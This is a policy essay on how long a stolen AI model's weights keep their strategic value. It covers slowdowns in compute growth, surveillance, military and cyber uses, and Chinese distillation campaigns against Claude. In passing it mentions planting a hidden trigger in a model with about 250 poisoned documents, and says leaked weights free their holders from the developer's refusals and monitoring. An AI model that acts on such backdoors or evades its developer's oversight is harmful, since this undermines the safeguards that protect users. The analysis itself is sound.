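One reply to the depreciation argument is that a model doesn't wear out. A copy of GPT-5 that could write a certain program in 2025 can still write it in 2026, and only its standing among other models has fallen. AISI makes the related point that downloaded copies of open-weight models, like stolen files, can't be withdrawn, so any danger they pose persists. An old model also remains good enough for some purposes.

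The reply is right about the model, but the same ability can achieve less as the world changes. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Once the software's owners fix a flaw and users install the fix, an attacker with a copy of the same model can no longer exploit that flaw, which leaves fewer easy targets. A model that summarises documents or translates intercepted messages loses much less of its usefulness this way, because those tasks don't depend on flaws that others can fix.

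Newer models can also do the same work for less. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as the other two. On the narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on average and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which include their profit, so a thief running Opus 4.5 on its own chips would pay less. Even so, a holder with few chips might switch from a stolen model to a newer one for such tasks while the stolen model was still more capable.

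The hardware needed for a given ability can also shrink. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that pattern holds, someone who steals a model that needs a rack of expensive chips could replace it a year later with a free one that runs on a good home computer.

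## How a slowdown in AI progress would lengthen the value of one model

Evidence from 2026 points to an acceleration in AI progress, with no sign of a slowdown by early December. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR calculated in November that OpenAI's pretraining had also been improving faster since the start of the year. Still, several forecasters expect the growth of compute to slow within a few years. If AI progress then slowed too, a stolen model could keep its value for longer, depending on who slowed down.

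### Slower leaders, slower followers and a pause

The stolen unreleased model from the earlier example scores 164 on Epoch's index, against 158 for the best public closed model and 150 for the best open-weight model. If developers' best models all improve by two points a month, open-weight models catch up with the stolen copy after seven months, and the copy is 24 points behind the frontier after a year.

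Suppose only the leading developers slow down, to one point a month. After a year the stolen copy is 12 points behind the frontier instead of 24. But open-weight models still gain two points a month, so anyone can download a model that matches the copy's score of 164 after seven months, as before. The thief's advantage over paying customers lasts longer, because the leaders also make the public closed models, which now take six months to reach 164 instead of three.

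If everyone slowed to one point a month, open-weight models would need 14 months to catch up. At a quarter of the original speed, they would need 28 months.

A pause that binds only the leaders has a different effect, because the thief can use the copy as a base for further training. Suppose the thief can improve a model by one point a month. After a year it has a model at 176, which is 12 points above the paused leaders. If it had started from the best open-weight model instead, it would have reached only 162, still behind the leaders. If the leaders then resumed at two points a month, they would need another year to catch up. They might catch up sooner if they had spent the pause buying chips and planning experiments.

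| Case | Copy after one year | Edge over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 points behind the frontier | 7 months |
| Leaders at half speed | 12 points behind | 7 months |
| Everyone at half speed | 12 points behind | 14 months |
| Leaders pause, thief adds one point a month | 12 points ahead of the leaders | 14 months |

The second row assumes that followers keep improving at the same speed when the leaders slow down. That may be too generous, since followers learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. Six months into that scenario, open-weight models would be only two points below the best public closed model, compared with an average of eight points in early 2026. If they could never get closer than eight points, they would slow down along with the leaders, and the thief's edge would lengthen to fourteen months.

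### What could slow the leaders first

Developers wait longer for larger amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in September 2025 that renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a data centre for a few billion dollars takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year, and investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. These delays would hold back the leaders most, because a follower working at a tenth of the scale has a shorter wait.

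Construction plans suggest that growth in the largest AI data centres may slow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months from August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch expected the record to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips in July, and the next record, 2.0 million, to come only in October 2027. At the earlier pace, capacity would have more than quadrupled in those fifteen months. However, two even larger sites should follow by January 2028, so the slowdown could be temporary.

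Money could run short too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to keep building, but lenders will want evidence that the data centres are profitable.

The largest models would also be the first to run out of human-written text. An online forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 might ideally learn from 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including a lot of poor material. Developers can repeat the same text several times during training, which eases the shortage for a while. Smaller developers need less text and would run out later.

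Research ideas could also become harder to find. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this effect, along with slower growth in compute and staff. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would probably slow the leaders well before the followers, because followers can keep learning methods that the leaders have already discovered.

### What could slow everyone

All developers depend on a few factories for advanced chips, and those factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could in theory supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The forecast projects a world total of only about 370 gigawatts by 2031, because other products need some of the machines and because memory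 and chip packaging are also scarce.

A shortage might not affect all developers equally. If the richest outbid the rest, the followers would slow down more than the leaders, and a stolen model would keep its advantage even longer.

### What a legal pause would cover

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, as *Reason* magazine reported in November. Congress has not passed either measure.

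An American law of this kind would bind American companies but not a foreign government that had stolen one of their models. The leaders could no longer respond to a theft in the usual way, by building something better, so protecting the weights would matter more before a pause than during normal competition. The narrower ban would leave ordinary training legal, so its effect would be closer to slowing the leaders than to stopping them completely.

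If everyone obeyed an international pause, open-weight developers would stop too, so the stolen copy would stay at the frontier and keep its advantage over open-weight models until the pause ended. The thief would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, because it would then be the only one still improving a frontier model.

### When compute growth might slow

Growth in the supply of compute has already slowed. The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

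The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Their growth would eventually have to slow to the world's rate.

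To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, since companies would still add chips, the chips would still improve, and researchers can train better models with the same amount of compute.

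The earlier forecast based on lead times looks too pessimistic so far. It assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year and predicted that longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The delays may still come, since both companies are now moving into the range where Epoch expects waits of several years.

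Europe 2031 gives the most specific forecast of a slowdown. It estimates that global AI compute historically grew 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and it expects the rate to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. It measures compute by data centres' electrical capacity, which leaves out the extra work that newer chips do with the same power.

Other forecasters expected a slowdown sooner, because developers had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that such growth couldn't last much more than a year, since reinforcement learning would soon take up most of the training budget. An early 2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted for the same reason that progress on METR's measure of task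 length would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for roughly a third of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects this lengthening to stop in about 2027, when runs reach a useful limit of around nine months.

These forecasts could still be right despite the acceleration in 2026, because some of the limits are a year or more away. But the acceleration suggests that developers can reach one limit without progress slowing overall, if they have found another way to improve their models by then.

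### How slower compute would affect progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They assume that the length of task a model can complete depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also need compute, E:

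dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β captures how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If both training compute and experimental compute grow half as fast, then so does A, and so does the length of task that models can complete. (These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.)

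The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families provide a partial check on the assumed relationship between training compute and task length, because each family uses much the same algorithms at several sizes. Within each family, task length rose with training compute roughly as assumed, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

In OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. On that basis, models are projected to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as on the existing trend. For 80 per cent reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

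The same rule gives a rough idea of what Europe 2031's forecast would mean for a stolen model. OpenAI's recent growth suggests that computing power per unit of electricity rises by about a third each year. With that gain included, the forecast implies that global computing power grows about 2.9-fold a year now and 1.7-fold in 2031, so growth slows by about half on a logarithmic scale. If points on Epoch's index followed the same rule, a seven-month edge would become about fifteen months by 2031.

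That result depends heavily on the assumption that compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI systems speed up research without needing more chips. If they did, slower compute growth might do little to prolong the usefulness of a stolen model.

### What a plateau does to the value of training capacity

If models improve by two points a month, a developer that can train new ones will have a model 24 points better after a year. At a quarter of that speed, the new model will be only six points better. The developer still has to pay for researchers, experiments and a large training run, but its customers have less reason to switch to the new model.

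A slowdown would also give the developer longer to earn money from its current model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for too short a time to cover its research costs, but it might have covered them if its successor had come later. If competitors caught up in the meantime, though, customers could ask for lower prices.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest several ways a company could keep its profits when rivals have similar models. It could specialise, as Anthropic has done with coding, or sign business customers to contracts that are harder to leave. It could also build systems that keep learning as customers use them, which would discourage them from switching. OpenAI already has close to a billion ChatGPT users and has started showing adverts to some of them. Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief any of these advantages.

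Chips would keep much of their value, because a company could use them to serve customers. Sevilla and colleagues assume that about 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute goes to inference. If OpenAI stopped all research and used that compute for inference too, it could handle about two and a half times as much usage. Customers would probably buy the extra capacity, at least at first. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold.

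Companies would also have time to make better use of the models they had. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* concluded that even a significant slowdown would leave room for gains from building AI into products and connecting it to other systems. A thief with a good model and competent engineers could do some of this for its own purposes.

Training capacity keeps some value during a plateau, because a developer can use it to make an existing ability cheaper. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) used a ninefold annual fall in the cost of running a model of given quality, the slowest estimate they considered. Some of that fall comes from better chips and software, which would also help a thief. But some comes from training smaller models to do the work of larger ones, and a thief without training capacity would be left running the old, expensive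 model. A developer that broke up its research teams would also struggle to respond if a new idea ended the plateau.

### Whether a slowdown favours theft or imitation

A government that can't buy the best model can steal it or wait for someone to release an equally good one for free. At the current pace of progress, that wait is seven months. If only the leading developers slow down, the wait is still seven months, and the free model is closer to the frontier when it arrives. If all developers slow to half speed, the wait doubles to fourteen months, so stealing the model saves more time.

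Gundlach and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect imitators to catch up. They compared a developer that increases its spending on training about 3.6-fold every year with one that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms increase what both can do with each dollar. They measured performance by loss, the model's error in predicting text, and used this relationship between loss and compute:

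L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The second term is error that no amount of compute removes. As the first term shrinks, each further multiplication of compute brings a smaller improvement. With the paper's figures, the richer developer's advantage grows for a little over three years and then declines. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

The evidence from real models was mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on a knowledge test. But in a comparison of models of the same size, the gap seemed to be steady or growing. It was also unclear whether the argument applied to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that aren't in human text.

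*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), an extension of this work by the same group, found that whether the leader's advantage lasts depends on the metric. If a score has a maximum, the cheaper model always catches up eventually, because both models approach the same limit. If it has no maximum, the gap generally closes only when the score grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the leader's advantage persists on that measure.

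Improvements in the same ability can stop mattering to one user and still matter to another. A programmer who checks a model's work every few hours will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible job will keep noticing improvements. Someone who cares about rare errors may also keep paying for the best model, since halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under one common estimate.

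A stolen copy is worse off than the cheap models in these studies because it doesn't improve unless its holder trains it. On a test with a maximum score, a very good copy could stay near the top indefinitely, but the imitators would get there too, and on a measure without a maximum they would pass it. Either way, the thief gets a head start, which a slowdown lengthens only if the imitators also slow down.

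Most of the likely causes of a slowdown favour imitation, because long construction times, shortages of money or text, and a lack of new ideas would all hold back the largest developers first. A chip shortage could favour theft instead, because it might hold back China, which makes most of the leading open-weight models. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at only about 5 per cent. If Chinese developers couldn't get enough chips to keep up their pace, a stolen American model would stay ahead of downloadable models for longer.

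## Which kinds of power need the newest model

Many uses of AI don't require the user to be ahead of anyone. A police force transcribing phone calls needs a model that does it accurately, and it loses nothing when somebody releases a better one. But an intelligence service trying to break into a well-defended network can be at a disadvantage with an older model, because the defenders may be using a newer one to search for the same flaws.

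### Good enough, or better than an opponent

Transcription is a threshold use, meaning that a copied model is good enough if its capability, C, is at least the level the task requires, T. It stays good enough as long as the task doesn't change. Breaking into a defended network is a contest, so the result depends on C − O, where O is the capability of the opponent's model or defences. If the opponent keeps improving and the copy doesn't, the difference shrinks and eventually turns negative.

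A threshold also limits how much a theft helps. In the earlier example, the stolen model scored 164 on Epoch's index, while the best open-weight model scored 150 and gained two points a month. If a task needs a score of 148, the thief could have downloaded a model for free. If it needs 160, the theft saves five months of waiting. If it needs 170, the stolen copy isn't good enough without further training, and a thief who can't provide that has to wait ten months for an open-weight model that is. So a government that can do a task with an old open-weight model needs neither frontier training capacity nor a stolen model for it.

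### Surveillance and censorship

Some of the best evidence that surveillance is a threshold use concerns software much older than today's chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police buy more of it after unrest, so comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading. The paper instead identifies the weather conditions that made protests more likely when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then checks whether those conditions had less effect where the police already had more of the technology.

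One standard deviation more facial-recognition AI bought by Chinese police cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and surveillance cameras cut it by half. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run places. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but police forces got a measurable political benefit from systems that are now dated. Those systems can still recognise faces even when newer models exist elsewhere.

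Censorship looks similar. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), found that AI now carries out much of the online censorship in China. Automated systems scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, and Baidu offers a version customers can run on their own servers.

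The systems still need people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job adverts for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense of which news stories might become sensitive. Internet users invent coded phrases, and the Communist Party changes what it will tolerate. A copied model trained only on data up to last year would miss some of these changes, although its holder could update it with new examples without making it more capable overall.

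Minority languages are a harder problem for a government relying on existing models. DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough to monitor Uyghur or Tibetan, because companies have little reason to invest in such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for specialised models. Building them takes some training capacity, though probably far less than a frontier model would.

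### Officials and soldiers

Besides surveillance, rulers need officials to carry out orders and soldiers to use force, and these people can refuse. In 1917, soldiers who refused to fire on crowds in Petrograd helped bring down the Russian tsar. A ruler who could replace officials and soldiers with AI would need less cooperation from other people.

A ruler who wants to replace officials and soldiers with AI mostly needs a model that passes a threshold of ability. An AI that replaces a tax official has to do the official's job, but it doesn't have to outperform a foreign model. The threshold is still high, because the system must work reliably with few people checking it. The ruler also needs enough chips to run it at the scale of a ministry, and replacing soldiers takes drones or other machines in addition to the model's weights.

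Armed forces are already trying to use models that trail the frontier. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe tenders published by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it in a training range for cyberattacks.

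Tenders show what units wanted, which may differ from what they have working. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) reports complaints from PLA experts that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and still relied heavily on manpower.

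Russia is at war, and its developers adapt open-weight models such as Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use on closed local systems, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS. The Russian military rates its AI for images and sound at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, but its AI for text at only 1 to 3. Commanders need text tools because they spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on paperwork. Part of the difficulty is that the military has no certified language tools that it considers safe to use, which stealing a newer model wouldn't solve. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) similarly argues that institutions hold back military AI in the United States more than technology does.

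CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found computers powerful enough to recognise targets but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. This kind of autonomy is a narrow ability that runs on a small onboard computer, and Russia achieved it without competing at the frontier of AI.

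How reliable such a system must be depends partly on who suffers from its mistakes. A Russian officer told an interviewer that drones and other unmanned systems hit about 300 targets a day. If a machine chose all of them and got one in a hundred wrong, it would hit three wrong targets a day. Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties in Ukraine, but it would probably tolerate fewer mistakes if the victims were its own troops. A ruler relying on machines for control at home might also fear that someone would hack them, and the machines' defenders would have to keep up with the attackers.

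A modest technology can reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs well before it can do all their work. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits did desk jobs.

### Cyberattack

The case for stealing the newest model is strongest in cyber operations. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage. He pointed to XBow, whose AI system had found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard for researchers who report them for rewards. He also mentioned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. If China wanted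 to know what Mythos could do, he said, "they have to steal it".

AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Someone who stole such a list could attack the affected software without having the model, but only until its makers fixed the flaws.

China has reasons for caution too. Lohn thinks the Chinese government fears depending on foreign technology that someone could cut off in a crisis. A stolen copy avoids that problem, but it might contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Researchers have shown that someone can plant such a trigger with as few as 250 documents in the training data. A government might accept that risk in a model it uses to look for flaws in foreign software, but not in one that runs its police.

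How much a thief can do with a short lead in hacking depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Lohn gives no average time for fixes but describes where delays occur. Some volunteers and companies that maintain software have stopped paying for reports of flaws because they receive too many. AI can help write a fix, but installing it is harder because some machines can't easily be restarted and a faulty fix can crash them.

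A thief who steals an unreleased model can keep an advantage from it even after defenders get an equally good one. People who find a software flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before making it public. Suppose the thief uses the model to find a flaw on the first day, and defenders get an equally good model three months later. If they find the flaw immediately and the maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, the thief can use it for about six months, and for longer against anyone who delays installing the patch. If the developer gives defenders early access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they may find the flaw first.

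Releasing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack people who haven't installed it. AI makes this quicker. These attackers don't need a model that can discover the flaw unaided, so a model several months behind the frontier may be good enough.

Many cyberattacks are close to threshold uses. Lohn says most past major intrusions exploited lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data. He also describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's technology in a chain of about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. The newest model matters most against defenders who have already fixed the easy problems.

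### Customers

The most capable AI model doesn't always win the most customers. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, while trailing the best American models. Lohn describes the Chinese strategy as seeking wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. Even large American companies use these models, because running them on their own servers keeps sensitive data away from OpenAI or Google.

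Price probably explains less of this than one might expect, at least for individuals. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) notes that free versions are so common that most users never directly encounter the price differences.

Wide use can then help a developer improve. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which adoption leads to further development, which attracts more users. Outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A thief who secretly held one stolen model would get no such help from users or outside developers. Each customer may have a threshold for how capable a model must be, but it tends to rise when competitors offer something better, and a company that can't train a successor will eventually fall below it. Chinese developers could compete without leading because they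 kept releasing new models.

### Where each view puts power

If a weights file is enough for the uses that matter, a leak could either spread power or concentrate it. Publishing the file would end the developer's monopoly and let any government or company with enough chips, along with some criminals, use the model. Keeping the leaked file secret would give the advantage to one group, such as a foreign spy agency or a few insiders at the developer who want to use the model without their colleagues knowing.

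Either group would be free of the developer's refusals and monitoring, but its chips would still limit how many copies it could run. A small group could plausibly use the model to break into important networks, but would struggle to run a country with it.

If training capacity is decisive, the companies and countries with the data centres and research teams hold the power. Large data centres are hard to hide and can't be moved. A government can regulate them, restrict their supply of chips or seize them, and an enemy can attack them. Neither can do this to a model's weights once enough people have copies in secret locations.

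China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, so McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting those laboratories' access to American chips would also hold back the PLA. That seems right for future models, but chip controls can't take away models the PLA already runs. The controls would do more to weaken China in contests than to stop it from using AI for translation or surveillance.

Countries that use foreign open-weight models are only partly independent of the models' developers. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Chinese models free Russia from Western cloud companies but make it more dependent on Beijing. T-Bank, for example, built its own language models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. China can't delete the copies that Russia has, but it could stop releasing new models, which would matter more for Russian cyber operations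 than for censorship.

Governments may oversee AI companies poorly even when they can see the companies' data centres. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, warned a US Senate committee that Congress and the president's administration could see little of how private companies were developing frontier AI. She recommended that the companies disclose test results and how far they had automated their own research. A government that seized a data centre could also concentrate power further, because it would then control the leading model as well as the army and the police.

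### When a short lead might be enough

A few months' advantage could have effects that last for decades. A faction might use a stolen model to win a struggle for power, then arrest its opponents and replace judges and military commanders. After that, it would need only adequate surveillance and censorship to stay in power. Its opponents might have a better model by the following year, but they would struggle to use it from prison or exile.

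Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence that political control can sustain itself. Two years after a facial-recognition company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it was producing about 49 per cent more software products, including products for ordinary businesses. Unrest led the police to buy AI, which helped suppress later unrest and strengthened the companies that supplied it. But this took years and happened under a government already firmly in power, so it is weak evidence on whether a new group could use a brief lead to take over.

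Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites reports that the United States used Claude in the military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Such an operation can change who governs a country, and a better model released later doesn't undo it. But the United States also had troops and aircraft, and the reports don't show that the operation depended on having the newest model.

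Several months with the best model wouldn't give a faction soldiers or make officials obey it, unless the model could replace them. A brief lead is therefore more dangerous in the hands of a president or security chief who already commands armed people and wants to escape the remaining limits on their power. One stolen model might be enough for such a leader to do that, even if they couldn't train its successor.

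## How far a copied model helps in training its successor

A copied model can shorten the work of building a better one. Its holder can study the design, continue training the copy, use it to teach or grade another model, or transfer to another model what the copy learned through reinforcement learning. Each route still leaves the holder with some work that requires its own training capacity.

### Reading the design from the file

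A weights file shows how many layers a model has and how wide they are. Many large models send each token through only a few of their specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and the file also shows how many experts there are. A company planning its own model could copy these choices and skip many of the experiments behind them. It would also know that the design works at full scale, which is expensive to test.

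Toner counts architectures among AI companies' algorithmic secrets, along with training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas. A copied model's weights file reveals much of the architecture but little of the other secrets, such as the data mix or the order of the training stages. Models memorise some of their training text, so someone with the file could recover fragments by generating a lot of output, but the fragments wouldn't show how the developer chose the rest of the text.

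Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, so a company whose methods are a year behind needs three times as much compute as the leader. If architecture accounts for half of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, and data and training methods for the rest, copying the architecture would reduce the multiple from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. The half is a guess and may be too high. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish their designs, so a thief would gain only from what a closed developer does differently. The saving also comes only once, because the copied file contains nothing about next year's design.

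### Training the copy further

A thief who continues training from the copied weights avoids the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how much further training can improve a base model. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and taught it to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, and the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. A thief could have started from V3's base weights just as well, but would have needed the chips and the expertise for this kind of training.

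A thief might get only the finished model, but a base model is often a better starting point for further training. Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, so further reinforcement learning has fewer distinct attempts to select from. New training can also damage existing skills, which developers usually prevent by mixing in some of the original training data. The thief doesn't have that data, but could use the copied model to generate a partial substitute.

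The copy's size is a harder limit to overcome. Its holder can add layers, but a much larger model would need a lot of new pretraining. If most progress comes from post-training, a thief could keep building on the same base for several rounds. But if pretraining is also improving quickly, as METR found at OpenAI in 2026, the developer's next model will start from a better base than the thief's.

### Using the copy to teach another model

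The holder can also use the copy to train a different model, perhaps a larger one. The simplest method is distillation, which trains the new model on the copy's answers. The copy can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade attempts at tasks that software can't check, such as writing a report. These methods save money on human experts, whom American developers pay through companies such as Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning.

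Without a confirmed theft to study, the best available evidence comes from companies that distil American models through public interfaces.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and on long tasks that require software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, producing scores for reinforcement learning.

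Larger campaigns followed. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of running campaigns, including one by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

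A distiller doesn't have to contact the American developer. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to Claude for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some resellers can afford this partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers. The customers include students, programmers and hobbyists, so blocking the Chinese developers' own accounts would leave much of the supply of logs in place.

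### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' joint advisory, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, calls these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

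They also disputed the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

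China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. It didn't address the allegations against each company, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The six companies didn't respond to The Next Web's requests for comment.

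Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made an earlier version of the charge in July, when he accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, cites other researchers who thought the accusation lacked evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

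Xia's dates don't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Uren reported that Anthropic was restoring access to Fable at the start of July, after the American government lifted export controls on it, so some customers had evidently used the model earlier. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers late in K3's training. But pretraining a model of 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than two weeks, so most of it must have come before any distillation from Fable.

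### How much distilled data contributes

The volume of traffic shows how much effort a company put into distillation, but not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the American disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and nobody has published that comparison for a leading Chinese model.

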